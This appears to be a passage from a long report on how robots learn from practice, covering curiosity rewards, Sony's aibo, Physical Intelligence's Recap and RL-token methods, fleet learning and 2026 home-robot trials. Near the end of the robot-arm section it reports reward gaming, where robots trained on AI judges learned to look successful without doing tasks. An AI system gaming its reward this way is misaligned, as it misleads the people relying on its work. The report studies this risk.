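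| Nothing (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Error above an estimated noise level | 1.86 |

When rewarded for prediction error, the simulated explorer soon spent all its time among the noisy squares. Rewarding one-step progress worked worse than random movement, because a single before-and-after comparison is noisy. Bhaskara and Wang's own method worked best. It trains a second network to estimate how much error will remain at each square after learning, and rewards only the error above that level. Hou and colleagues also use a second network to steady their measure of progress, but they still describe exploration amid noise as an open problem.

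The Okinawa team studied the effects of noise before it turned to language. In *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2024) ran simulated agents through mazes. Noise hindered agents rewarded for prediction error more than it hindered agents rewarded for a change in their internal estimate (D in the later study). A new pattern of static looks different from the last one but gives an agent little reason to revise its estimate.

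None of these rewards decreases when an experiment causes harm. A robot that has never dropped a glass can learn a lot from dropping the first few, and its predictions will improve each time. A curious robot in a home would need separate limits on what it may try.

### What robot pets learned and what their designers scripted

AIBO was also a consumer product, which Sony launched in 1999, dropped in 2006 and brought back in 2018 as "aibo". The Straits Times' *Sony to end sales of robot pet dog Aibo in Japan* (2026) reports that Sony will stop selling it in Japan once stocks run out but will keep selling it in the United States.

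According to Sony's *Getting to know aibo*, a guide for owners, the current model learns the faces of people it sees often, the layout of its territory, a growing number of words, and new tricks, which owners reinforce with praise. Its character changes with how people treat it, and it may become clingy or wild. The guide also warns that aibo, like a puppy, may not obey its owner. Sony also sends software updates, so an owner who notices a new habit may not know whether it came from the robot's experience or from an update.

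An aibo can learn whose face it is looking at, but Sony's designers planned in advance how it approaches that person. *aibo ERS-1000 Interaction Development*, a 2018 presentation by a Sony engineer, divides the space around the robot into three zones. Within 5 metres, aibo detects that someone is there. Within 3 metres, it tries to bring itself and the person closer together, and within 1.5 metres it interacts. Sony's *AIBO Brochure*, for an earlier model, advertised an instinct to satisfy curiosity, but this sales language does not show that customers' robots ran the software from the playground experiment.

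Menik and Jayalath (2026), in *Beyond Tasks*, compare AIBO with two other robot pets, MiRo and LOVOT. They say that AIBO's behaviour changed over time as it learned, but they mainly describe how MiRo and LOVOT were designed. MiRo is a small companion robot whose control system imitates an animal's brain and chooses between competing behaviours in real time. LOVOT, a Japanese home robot, uses continuous behaviours and reflexes that its makers designed. Choosing well among built-in behaviours can make a robot seem alive, but by itself it is not learning after deployment.

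### The case for starting with a pet

Menik and Jayalath of the University of Georgia think today's robots could use more of what these pets were designed to do. Researchers have concentrated on tasks such as folding and fetching, but an animal also keeps track of its surroundings while it does something else. A dog chasing a ball can still notice a stranger, keep its distance and give up the chase. In their September 2026 paper, Menik and Jayalath call this the "ethological behavioral substrate", after ethology, the study of animal behaviour. It is a layer between basic skills, such as balance and grasping, and advanced ones, such as using tools or following instructions, and it governs what the robot attends to, how close it comes to people, and when it starts or stops engaging with them.

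Coordination is the difficult part. Carrying soup to the table and stopping for a toddler may each be easy, but the robot also has to recognise which matters more at that moment and return to the soup afterwards. Menik and Jayalath leave the design open. One large vision-language-action model could learn the whole layer, or several smaller models could share the work. Some of the training data could come from real animals wearing sensor harnesses.

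They think a pet would be a good first product, partly because owners expect pets to have habits and preferences, so changes in its behaviour need not look like faults. It also doesn't need to handle objects precisely, which is still difficult for robots. People naturally praise and correct pets, which gives the robot steady feedback. A pet stays active between tasks, so it gathers experience when a chore robot might be idle.

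This is a research proposal that has not been tested in an experiment, and Menik and Jayalath say only that a pet "may" make changing behaviour easier to accommodate. Sony's guide supports this a little, since it presents disobedience as part of aibo's character, but it does not show how owners react. Natural correction could also go wrong. According to the guide, aibo takes a smile as a compliment, so an owner who laughs when the dog knocks over a plant may encourage it to do so again.

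### Attachment, privacy and hot pans

Some owners clearly become attached. Gulf News' *Sony discontinues Japan sales of robot puppy 'aibo'* quotes a fan who had been "in a daze" since Sony's announcement. But a few posts by devoted fans are weak evidence of how ordinary owners feel or how much bad behaviour they would accept. On loneliness, Menik and Jayalath cite a systematic review of pet ownership, whose findings may not apply to robots.

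Attachment could also make a learning robot harder to oversee. An owner who had spent a year raising a robot pet might live with its bad habit rather than restore an earlier version. The pet's character also depends on its manufacturer. An aibo needs a subscription to Sony's cloud service to develop, and if that service ended, its owner could lose much of what makes the dog familiar. Sony has said it will keep the service running in Japan.

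Privacy is a more definite problem. Sony's *Help Guide* (2018) says that aibo picks up human voices through its microphones and learns about its surroundings through cameras and sensors. The cloud service stores what aibo has learned by watching and listening, along with its photos. *Sony's Aibo Robot Dog Is Coming to America* (IEEE Spectrum) describes the cloud as both a database and the AI engine behind each dog's personality, so an owner cannot easily have that personality without uploading data.

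Menik and Jayalath acknowledge that the sensing that helps a robot adapt also exposes more sensitive information. They suggest collecting less data, processing it on the robot and restricting who can see it. But collecting less data conflicts with part of their case for robot pets, which is that a pet could gain a lot of experience during its idle hours. During those hours it would also be recording someone's living room, including guests who never agreed to be recorded. A curiosity reward could increase the privacy risk by sending the robot into rooms it has not yet seen.

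The step from a pet to a kitchen robot has the least support. Menik and Jayalath cite no study of whether people who tolerate an unruly robot pet would tolerate the same behaviour from a machine that handles knives or hot pans. Their argument gives a reason to doubt it, since it relies on a pet having little precise work to do. An aibo is about 30 centimetres long, and very little happens if it ignores "sit". The curious robots in Okinawa failed at about one unpractised command in seven. At 20 such commands a day, that would mean about three failures, which people might find endearing in a pet but unacceptable in a robot carrying boiling water.

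It could be worse if people did extend this tolerance to chore robots. Someone who had spent years forgiving a robot dog's mistakes might stand too close to a chore robot or laugh off a near miss.

A robot pet's animal-like layer may carry over to a household robot better than the owner's patience does. Noticing a child and breaking off a task are useful whether a robot is playing or cooking. The right distance from people depends on the task, because aibo's designers wanted it to draw people to within 1.5 metres, but a robot holding a hot pan needs to keep them away. A robot praised for years for coming close would have learned the wrong habit for cooking. Its developers would have to make its distance depend on what it was holding, and test that before letting it pick up a pan.

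## Robot arms that get better at a task by practising it

A robot that folds shirts or loads a dishwasher has to be far more precise than a robot pet, and demonstrations alone rarely make it precise enough, because small errors compound. If the gripper picks up a shirt slightly off-centre, the cloth hangs in a way that no demonstration covered, and the robot's next error will probably be larger. Imitation can easily get a robot to succeed half the time, but getting it to succeed every time is very hard, according to *π∗0.6* (2025), a blog post by Physical Intelligence, which develops vision-language-action models.

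Physical Intelligence has published two methods that let robot arms improve through practice. Recap, from November 2025, retrains an entire model after several hundred attempts at a task. RL tokens, from March 2026, leave the large model unchanged and train a small network on the robot while it practises.

### One round of Recap

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) introduced Recap in a preprint, *π∗0.6*, and Amin and colleagues (2026) published a revised version at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems. They begin with a general model that has already learned from demonstrations on many tasks and robots. They train it further on demonstrations of one task, such as folding shirts, and then carry out one or more rounds of practice:

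1. The robot attempts the task several hundred times. During some attempts an expert watches, takes over the controls when the robot makes a mistake, and shows it how to recover.
2. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. A computer trains a value function, a second neural network that takes the camera images and the instruction and predicts how many steps remain until success.
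4. Using these predictions, the computer marks each recorded movement as good or bad.
5. It retrains the policy on all the data for that task so far, with the mark as an extra input.

The marks link a result to the movement that caused it. A robot making espresso may fail to lock the portafilter (the handled basket that holds the coffee) into the machine because it gripped the handle at a bad angle much earlier. As soon as the robot makes the bad grip, a good value function predicts a longer wait for success.

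### How Recap scores a movement

The robot takes 50 steps a second, and the reward at each step is

r = 0 at the end of a successful attempt
r = −C at the end of a failed attempt
r = −1 at every other step

where C is a number large enough to give every failed attempt a low score. The value V of a situation is the total reward still to come, so a robot that is 60 steps from success has a value of about −60. The advantage of a stretch of movement measures how much better it went than the value function expected:

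A = (rewards during the stretch) + V(after) − V(before)

Suppose the value function predicts that the task will take 60 more steps. The robot takes 10, and the prediction falls to 40. The advantage is −10 + (−40) − (−60) = +10, because the robot did in 10 steps what was predicted to take 20. If the robot had crumpled the shirt instead and the prediction had risen to 75, the advantage would have been −10 − 75 + 60 = −25. Amin and colleagues measure the advantage over 50 steps, or one second, while the robot is practising a task.

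The software then compares A with a threshold and adds the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the policy's input. The researchers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's practice data counts as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, where demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow policy, they set it so that only about 10% did. A movement could therefore turn out better than predicted and still be labelled negative.

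After training, the robot always receives the positive mark, which prompts the policy to produce the kind of movement that earned that mark. The value function is not running then, so it cannot filter out unsafe movements or warn that an attempt is going wrong.

Training on bad movements as well as good ones helped. Amin and colleagues gave the same data to two established methods, one of which largely ignores poor movements, and neither improved much on the policy that had learned from demonstrations. An optional setting exaggerates the difference between the policy's output with the mark and without it. The researchers kept it moderate because high values can make the robot's motions too aggressive.

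### Shirts, espresso and cardboard boxes

The test robot had three cameras and two stationary arms with simple grippers. It practised each task in the place where the researchers later tested it. They compared Recap with two earlier general models and with versions trained only on demonstrations. The last column below shows the change from a model that had already been trained on demonstrations of the same task, the most demanding of these comparisons.

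| Task | Time limit | Success rate with Recap | Successes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 seconds | Over 90% | Up 50% after two rounds |
| Fold a button-up shirt | 500 seconds | Under 90% | More than doubled |
| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | Over 90% | More than doubled |
| Fold, label and stack a box | 600 seconds | About 90% for folding and for labelling | Doubled after the second round |

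Failures fell by about half on the button-up shirt and espresso tasks. The policy for varied laundry trained on 11 kinds of garment, from socks to jeans, but was scored only on button-up shirts, one of the hardest kinds.

After the first round of training on box assembly, the robot succeeded more often but finished fewer boxes per hour than before. The large gain in boxes per hour came only with the second round. Each round used 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with human corrections.

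The company also ran the robots for long periods. One made espresso for 13 hours according to the paper, or 18 hours (5:30 am to 11:30 pm) according to the blog post. Another folded 50 unfamiliar garments over more than two hours in a home new to it, and a third assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. These runs are weaker evidence of reliability than the success rates, because a robot can run without interruption and still spill coffee or fold shirts badly.

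### Removing one specific fault

A household will often want to correct one of a robot's habits without changing the others. Amin and colleagues tested this kind of correction by laying an orange T-shirt flat in a position that often led the robot to fold it with the collar facing down. They counted an attempt as a success only if the collar ended up centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

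According to the paper's main text, the robot learned this entirely from its own attempts, but the appendix to the 2025 preprint lists 658 correction episodes for the same test, so it is unclear how much human help the robot needed. The test shows that Recap can remove a known fault, though the researchers used only one shirt in one starting position. They did not report whether the robot got worse at folding anything else, which a household would need to know.

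Recap seems better at preventing mistakes than at recovering from them. *Learning to Fold* (2026) describes a prizewinning entry in a robot folding competition that combined Recap-style marks with a related method. The combination helped the robot fold more cleanly on the first try, but rescuing a badly tangled garment remained hard. A likely reason, given in *RePO-VLA* (2026), is that a fairly competent robot seldom gets into serious trouble during practice and so collects few examples of getting out of it. That paper's method deliberately makes objects slip or shift and records how to recover. In a kitchen, the rare serious failures matter most, such as a toppled stack of plates or a pan sliding off the hob.

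### RL tokens: a small network beside a frozen model

Recap is slow and expensive. One round takes 20 to 520 hours of computing on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. The average is about 200 hours, or more than eight days on a single chip. Xu and colleagues, also at Physical Intelligence, wanted a robot to improve within an afternoon.

The researchers first train the large model on one to ten hours of demonstrations of the task. At the same time, they train an added part that compresses the model's internal picture of the scene into a short list of numbers, called the RL token. A second added part learns to rebuild the full picture from the token alone, which forces the token to keep the important information. The researchers then freeze the large model and both added parts. During practice, two small networks learn from the token. One, the critic, predicts how likely a movement is to lead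 to success, and the other, the actor, adjusts the movements that the large model proposes.

The actor could in principle learn any movement at all, so training pulls it towards the large model's proposal. It minimises

L = −Q(x, a) + β‖a − ã‖²

Here x is the situation, a is the actor's movement, ã is the proposal, and Q is the critic's prediction. The last term grows with the square of the distance between the two movements, and β sets the strength of the pull. Suppose the critic predicts 0.70 for the proposal and 0.90 for a movement at a distance of 0.5 from it. With β = 1, the penalty is 0.25, which lowers the second movement's score to 0.65, so training favours the proposal. With β = 0.5, the penalty is only 0.125 and the score is 0.775, so training favours the second movement.

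This pull matters for safety, but it isn't a hard limit. A large enough predicted gain will outweigh it, and the critic can be wrong, especially early in training. When Xu and colleagues removed the pull, performance dropped more than when they removed any other part of the method. When they separately stopped showing the actor the large model's proposal, the robot eventually did as well on an easy task, but it failed more often while learning and sometimes behaved very strangely.

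During training, an operator also decides when the small network takes control. The large model handles the easy parts, such as picking up the screwdriver, and the operator hands over to the small network only for the difficult part, which lasts 5 to 20 seconds. The large model can later learn to make this handover itself. As with other add-ons, switching off the small network restores the frozen model's behaviour.

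### What a robot can learn in 15 minutes

Xu and colleagues tested the method on four tasks: driving a tiny screw, fastening a zip tie, plugging in an Ethernet cable and plugging in a charger. On the difficult part of the screw task, success rose from 20% to 65%. When the robot did the whole task, including picking things up, success improved by 40% for the screw and 60% for the zip tie. The researchers report that these gains took about five hours of robot data per task.

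Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reports that the robot learned fastest on the Ethernet cable task, which needed 15 minutes of practice data, or two hours including resets and other delays. The median time to insert the plug fell from 228 steps (about 4.6 seconds) to 66 (about 1.3 seconds). Human operators controlling the same robot took 146 steps, and half of the trained robot's attempts were faster than every human demonstration. The original model could already insert the cable reliably, so practice mainly made the robot faster.

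Much of the extra speed came from hesitating less. The original model would approach the port, back off, adjust and try again, sometimes repeatedly. The trained robot pushed the plug in with one smooth motion, and if it missed, it kept pressing and wiggled the plug until it went in. Nobody had demonstrated this technique. It works well on a cable, but a robot that used it to fit a wine glass into a crowded rack could snap the stem. A resident who had watched the slower robot for months would have no reason to expect the new behaviour.

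The two methods also differ in how much opportunity they give for testing. A round of Recap produces one new policy, which the manufacturer can test before any customer's robot uses it. With RL tokens, the small networks update hundreds of times a second, and the robot's behaviour can change after each attempt. Physical Intelligence suggests that robots could learn this way during deployment. A household would then be using untested versions of the policy, unless the robot practised with a copy and used the old version for everything else until someone approved the new one.

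### Starting each round from the same place

In each round of Recap, the researchers keep the data from earlier rounds but train a new policy and value function from the original pre-trained copies. They found that this helped avoid drift over several rounds. They add in the preprint that continuing from the latest policy might also work, but neither version of the paper directly compares the two approaches.

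The choice makes updates easier to undo. Suppose a robot learns in March to slam cupboard doors because slamming is quick. Recap starts April's training from a network that has never practised on those cupboards, rather than from the one that learned to slam doors, and the manufacturer can delete the March attempts before training again. An auditor could also examine the saved model and the list of attempts without tracing a long chain of earlier policies.

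Even with a fixed starting point, the robot's behaviour can drift. The robot collects April's data using March's policy, so many of the new attempts will include slammed doors, and the value function may score those attempts highly because slamming saves time. Someone has to notice the habit and either delete the examples or relabel them.

*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapted Recap to a humanoid robot for shops and also restarted from the pre-trained model each time. Evidence is mixed on whether this is necessary. Hu and colleagues measured little forgetting, but that result depended on reinforcement learning and may not apply to Recap. Although Recap uses rewards to mark its data, it trains the policy to reproduce recorded movements, which is closer to imitation.

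Two other papers suggest caution. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) found severe forgetting when models learned by imitating one set of real-world demonstrations after another, and argues that existing tests make models look more robust than they are. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) found that reinforcement learning also causes catastrophic forgetting, though it studied models that interpret images and text, not robots.

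Amin and colleagues avoid part of the problem by training a separate specialist policy for each task, so practice at making espresso cannot harm the policy that folds shirts. This is practical for a café or a factory, but a household robot with 30 chores would need 30 policies, or a single model that learned all the chores together.

### What success and speed leave out

Recap's reward counts whether the robot succeeded and how long it took. RL tokens use a similar reward, in which success is worth more the sooner it comes. Neither reward includes a term for noise, force, scratched furniture or how close an arm came to someone's face. If a robot saves half a second by banging a mug down without breaking it, its score goes up by 25.

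Waiting can also lower the score. Suppose a toddler walks up and the robot stops for one second. It uses 50 steps and gets no closer to finishing, so the advantage is −50 + V − V = −50, and the software marks the pause as bad. If the training data had included many such pauses, the value function's estimate might already account for the delay, and waiting would score close to 0. But reaching past the toddler would then score above 0, so this reward would still favour a near miss that saves time over a safe pause.

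The success label can cover some of these harms. In the espresso test, a spilled drink or a dropped portafilter counted as a failure, and the judges of the box task checked for damage. But every failure carries the same penalty, C. Most of the box failures happened because the robot ran out of time, which is penalised as heavily as destroying the box. In a home, a robot would receive the same penalty for taking too long to put away a knife as for dropping it on someone's foot.

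Two benchmarks from June 2026 suggest that robots can do a good deal of damage while successfully completing a task. *OopsieVerse* (2026) tested GR00T, a vision-language-action model from Nvidia, on simulated household tasks and counted how often it finished without damaging anything. Even when GR00T had a high success rate, its rate of safe success was often much lower. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) measured problems such as excessive force and found that the models with the highest success rates were not always the safest. It also found that a real robot arm sometimes completed tasks unsafely. Neither benchmark tested Recap, but both point to a risk in training on success alone, because harmful successes would count as good examples.

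Faster movement near people is another concern, because an arm moving twice as fast has four times the kinetic energy and can do much more harm if it hits someone. Some of the gains came from hesitating less, which does not necessarily raise the arm's peak speed. A manufacturer could measure peak speed and contact force before and after practice, and penalise both in the reward. The manufacturer would also need to set fixed limits that practice cannot change, because a large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh any penalty.

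### Who would judge the robot's work at home?

The experiments relied on staff to label each attempt and put the objects back before the next one, and on experts to take over when the robot made mistakes. Each round of T-shirt practice used 300 attempts across four robots. A family that gave its robot ten shirts a day would need 30 days for one round, and somebody would have to judge all 300 attempts.

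A resident's labels would also mean something different from a trained judge's. The company's judges used written criteria for the quality of each fold. A resident might mark a shirt as a success because it looks fine from across the room, or as a failure because the robot made too much noise. Two residents might disagree about how to fold it. The robot would receive only a yes or a no, without the reason for it.

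Recap gives even more weight to human corrections, marking every one as good whatever the value function predicts, so the policy learns to copy them. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that even an expert's correction may not be the best movement. A tired or careless person could therefore teach the robot a bad habit. Most residents will not have the equipment or skill to steer two robot arms, so the obvious alternative is for a company employee to do it remotely.

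A robot also becomes harder to correct as it improves. Amin and colleagues collected no corrections for the T-shirt task because the robot had become nearly as fast as the expert, which left little time to step in. Anyone who relied on grabbing the controls to prevent an accident would have the same problem.

Software could replace the human judge, but tests from early 2026 found serious errors in its scoring. *RoboReward* (2026) tested Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robots. It gave full marks to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey still in the air above the towel where it belonged, and 2 out of 5 to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer. *Robometer* (2026) found that *RoboReward*'s own reward model often gave full marks in cluttered scenes to a robot that was handling the wrong object.

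Practice makes scoring errors worse, because the robot learns to repeat whatever earns a high score. *SOLE-R1* (2026) used general models such as GPT-5 and Gemini as the only source of reward. The robots mostly learned to look successful without doing the task, for instance by holding an object close to its target. The paper's own judge failed differently, more often giving scores too flat or noisy for the robot to learn from. The second failure is safer in a home, because a robot that learns nothing keeps its old behaviour. Newer models may judge better, but a manufacturer would need to test them on a robot that is learning from their scores, not just on a fixed set of videos.

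### Later work in 2026

Reinforcement learning from robots' own work has "recently become practical at scale", according to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey from November that gives Recap as its example. Researchers have found a weakness in the method. The value function scores the same attempts it learned from, so it can partly memorise how each one ended. *SimPT* (2026) corrected the scores, in part by smoothing out sudden jumps in the predictions. On a real cable-insertion task, successes rose from 18 to 24 out of 25 attempts.

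Physical Intelligence has moved back towards a single general model. Its *π0.7* (2026) reports that the new model performs as well as fine-tuned specialists on a wide range of tasks. These include the laundry, espresso and box tasks from Recap, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. The model's training data includes failed and slow attempts tagged for quality and speed, which extends Recap's good-or-bad mark. The company has also given its models a memory for tasks longer than ten minutes.

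People still choose what robots learn through Physical Intelligence's commercial service. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a system, open for testing since October, in which other companies upload data, train a model and run it on their own robots. Developers collect demonstrations, test the result and use the failures to decide what data to collect next, so a mistake on the job changes the robot's behaviour only after a developer has decided what to do about it.

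The largest practice experiment so far, described in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), pooled the experience of up to 96 robots on five tasks, including folding a T-shirt and packing a phone into its box. When a robot fails, the software takes up to three seconds of recording from just before the failure and searches the fleet's successful attempts for the most similar moments. It then trains the shared policy on those successes more often. The robots never copy a failed movement. After the initial training they need no human corrections, though people still label each attempt and reset the scene.

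Average success rose from 81.0% to 97.3% in tests on two robots that had contributed no data. Human operators steering the same robots averaged about 81%. The researchers' own versions of Recap and RL tokens scored 11.5 and 12.3 percentage points lower than the new method. On phone packing, their version of Recap fell from 79.2% to 75.0%. These comparisons probably understate both older methods, since Recap had only one round of training and RL tokens used only one robot.

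Success at packing phones reached 98.3% with a fleet of 96 robots, but only 86.7% with 16. With eight, the policy ended up worse than before practice, perhaps because so few robots did not collect enough varied successes to learn from. A robot that learns alone in one home has even less to draw on, but its job is easier because it needs to work only in that home, while the experiment tested the policy on other robots. The eight-robot result is still a good reason to compare a home robot's new policy with its old one before making the switch.

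## Household robots in real homes in 2026

Physical Intelligence's robot arms practised with staff on hand to reset the scene and judge each attempt. During 2026, several companies took robots into homes without that support. The Californian company Figure tested a humanoid robot that worked by itself in 30 homes. Tau Robotics cleans homes in San Francisco with humanoids that people steer from elsewhere. 1X is taking orders for a robot that does simple chores alone and gets remote help with the rest. According to the companies, nearly all the learning happens centrally, from recordings, rather than in the home.

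In January, Figure's best demonstration was one task in one kitchen. According to Ngo's *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* (2026), the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, using 61 actions. The Decoder noted that Figure did not give an error rate or say how many attempts the footage took. The software, Helix 02, had learned from data collected in the places where it would later work, according to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026). In September, Figure tested a new version, Helix 2.5, in homes the robot had never entered, and published a success rate.

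### Three chores in 30 unfamiliar homes

Figure started from one general model and trained it separately for each of three chores, using data from outside the 30 test homes. It then used the three resulting policies in all 30 homes without further training. None of the toys, towels or bedding in the test had appeared in the training data for the chores. Staff scattered the toys and crumpled the towels in no set pattern.

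The rules for success were strict, as Infobae describes them:

- **Toys:** all 13 to 15 had to end up in a basket, with a limit of one minute per toy.
- **Towels:** each had to be folded with its corners within an inch of each other, in at most three minutes.
- **Bed:** the pillows and both upper corners of the duvet had to reach the top third of the bed, with the duvet smooth. The limit was one minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet.

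PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026) summarizes, in Korean, Figure's results for a humanoid model that did housework in 30 homes it had not seen before, and gives the counts for each chore. A robot that put away 14 of 15 toys got no credit, and a success with the towels meant folding all four and putting them in the basket. An attempt also failed if a person had to step in for safety.

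| Chore | Without pretraining on human behaviour | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Fold four towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Put away toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Make a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure usually gives the lower overall rate as 9%, although 35 of 420 is 8.3%. Both versions had the same network design and training on the chores. They differed only in their starting weights, which were random in one version and learned from Index, Figure's collection of human behaviour, in the other.

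Figure's Index consists of videos that people record of everyday activities with a phone app or wearable cameras. Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, reports more than 86,000 active participants a week and about 35 minutes of new video every second, equivalent to about 2,100 people filming at once. In an earlier Figure experiment, *Project Go-Big*, a robot learned to walk through cluttered homes on spoken command entirely from video of people moving around their own homes, with no robot demonstrations.

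None of the three chores makes up more than 1.9% of Index, and Figure offers this as evidence that the robot did not succeed just because it had seen so much bed-making. But 1.9% can still be a lot of video, since Index currently grows by about 50,000 hours a day and 1.9% of one day's growth is over 900 hours.

The robot corrected some of its own mistakes. It stepped back to get a better stance and walked around a bed to fix a fold. When it failed to pick up one object, it tried again from another angle, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). Its policy stayed frozen after deployment, so it did not learn from these corrections.

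The homes may also have been easier than most. Figure rented them for the test, and 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), a Chinese technology article, says they looked like 30 well-lit show homes. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out that a product would also have to cope with children, pets and hot appliances.

### Why a robot that folds well still fails

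A chore with many parts can fail often even when the robot does each part fairly well. If every part succeeds with probability p, and the parts are independent, the whole chore succeeds with probability

P = pⁿ

where n is the number of parts. For the towels, P was 0.62 and n was 4, which gives a p of about 0.89 per towel. For 14 toys and a P of 0.40, p is about 0.94. The robot was therefore probably better with each toy than with each towel, although it finished the toy chore less often. These are rough estimates, because a slippery table or a dark room could spoil several parts at once.

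Sunday Robotics, which is developing a rival home robot, reports that its ACT-2 model folded 778 of 785 garments (99.1%) without help. 极客公园 warns against comparing this directly with Figure's result, since Sunday counted single garments and Figure counted sets of four towels. By the formula, a robot that folds 99.1% of single garments would fold four in a row about 96% of the time, still far above Figure's 62%. The remaining gap could come from the robots, the fabrics, the rooms or the need to put each towel in a basket.

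The robots are also slow. In Figure's video, the robot made few errors with four towels but took more than five minutes, according to 智东西. A household might accept that pace if the robot could work unattended, but not if someone had to watch it.

### Ten chores a day at 56%

A robot that attempted ten chores a day with a 56% success rate would leave an average of 4.4 unfinished or badly done each day. All ten would go well on about one day in 330 (0.56¹⁰ ≈ 0.3%). Residents would have to check all ten chores to find the failures, which could take longer than doing some of them by hand.

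At 99.1%, the same household would have no failures on 91% of days, or about one failure every 11 days. Tony Zhao, Sunday's chief executive, centred his public criticism of Figure's result on reliability, arguing that useful work requires it as well as generalisation.

The daily arithmetic depends on failures being spread evenly, which is unlikely with a frozen policy. Figure's 140 attempts at each chore come to fewer than five per home, so the 56% is mainly an average across homes. The robot might make one family's bed without trouble but fail at another's every morning. The second family would benefit most from a robot that learned in the home, because a robot that didn't would keep failing in the same way.

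### Cleaning by remote operation

Tau Robotics began sending humanoid robots into San Francisco homes in late July 2026, for $30 an hour. PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* reports that the robots vacuum, wipe counters, empty the trash and clear light clutter. They do not use ladders, work outdoors or handle biohazards, medication or cash. An adult has to stay home for the whole visit.

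These robots do a wider mix of work than Figure's did in its test because people supply most of the skill. *Tau Robotics*, a page by the company's investor Pebblebed, says that a trained remote operator controls each robot in real time and sees the home through its cameras. Humanoid Guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid home cleaning at $30 an hour* describes the staff as monitoring the robots and notes that there are no figures on how much the robots do by themselves. The service is therefore evidence that a humanoid robot is physically able to clean a real home, but not that its software can do the work without a person's help.

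Tau wants to use data from these visits to train a model that can eventually clean without an operator. Such data is scarce because there is no collection of robot housework recordings comparable to the web. Each robot has its own operator, and the $30 fee also has to cover that person's time, so the recordings may be worth as much to Tau as the fee.

Xue predicts in *Teleoperation-as-a-Service (TaaS)* that many of the first home robots will rely on remote operators until autonomy improves. Xue compares this approach to Tesla's Autopilot, which improves using data from cars already on the road. The comparison is imperfect because drivers correct Autopilot for free, while a robot company has to pay its operators.

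Barrientos reports in *Gatsby's Robot Housemaid Makes First U.S. House Call* that a rival service, Gatsby, completed its first paid cleaning in San Francisco on 14 May 2026. Gatsby charges a flat $150, as much as Tau charges for five hours. Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150* reports that a remote operator may take over when the robot encounters something it cannot handle.

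Weave Robotics, also in San Francisco, has chosen a narrower task. Its Isaac 0 stays in one spot and only folds laundry. According to New Atlas, the owner leaves a pile of clean clothes on a table, and the robot folds it in 30 to 90 minutes with remote help from a person. In a laundry trial, Weave's robot worked autonomously for 92% of its running time. At that rate, a 90-minute load would need about seven minutes of human control, and one person could in principle help about a dozen robots.

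That 92% is a share of time, not a success rate. A person might take over for only ten seconds to keep a shirt from ending up inside out. Under rules like Figure's, a load that needed one such intervention would probably count as a failure. The household would still get its laundry folded, so occasional human help is a practical step between the laboratory and full autonomy.

### NEO: many orders, no confirmed deliveries

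1X's NEO is a soft-bodied humanoid robot that is 168 cm tall and weighs 30 kg. It costs $20,000 to buy or $499 a month to rent, with a six-month minimum (Merritt, 2026, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*). One month's rent would pay for nearly 17 hours of Tau's cleaning.

1X launched the robot in October 2025 and reports that it sold out its first year of production, more than 10,000 robots, in five days (1X, 2026). Most of these were reservations rather than completed sales, and customers could make one with a refundable $200 deposit. 1X's *PRE-ORDER TERMS* allow the company to cancel an order at any time for any reason.

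The company's factory in Hayward, California, started full-scale production in April 2026. The first robots went to its laboratory and to internal home tests, with customer deliveries planned for later in the year. Dagens PS's *Robotmiljonären köper lyxstuga för 89 miljoner*, a Swedish article from autumn 2026, found no confirmation that deliveries had begun. There is therefore no established body of owners' reports, and pre-order numbers don't measure how well NEO works.

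The most detailed outside test dates from October 2025, when The Wall Street Journal spent a day with NEO at its maker's headquarters. The robot completed no task by itself, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. A person in a virtual-reality headset controlled it throughout. Even so, it took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, according to Smartmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*.

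In January, 1X (2026) announced a new model for its NEO robot that draws on internet video and robot data to attempt requests involving unfamiliar objects. In the press release, 1X says that NEO is "starting to learn on its own". However, a robot can attempt a new request by generalising from its earlier training, without learning anything after deployment.

According to The Robot Report, NEO is supposed to open doors, fetch items and turn off lights from the first day. 1X will block cooking at first. For a job NEO doesn't know, an owner can book a session with a remote employee, whom the company calls an expert. Each session also provides training data for the model that all NEO robots share, so a session in one home would help teach the robots in others.

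Other makers are further behind. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Tesla now aims to deliver its Optimus humanoid to customers in late 2027. The company blames the delay on the robot's hands, durability and AI.

### What remote helpers can see

A 1X expert sees the home through the robot's two wide-angle cameras, which are at about the height of an adult's eyes. The owner has to schedule the session and then admit the expert by voice or phone. While the expert is connected, the light rings on the robot's head change colour.

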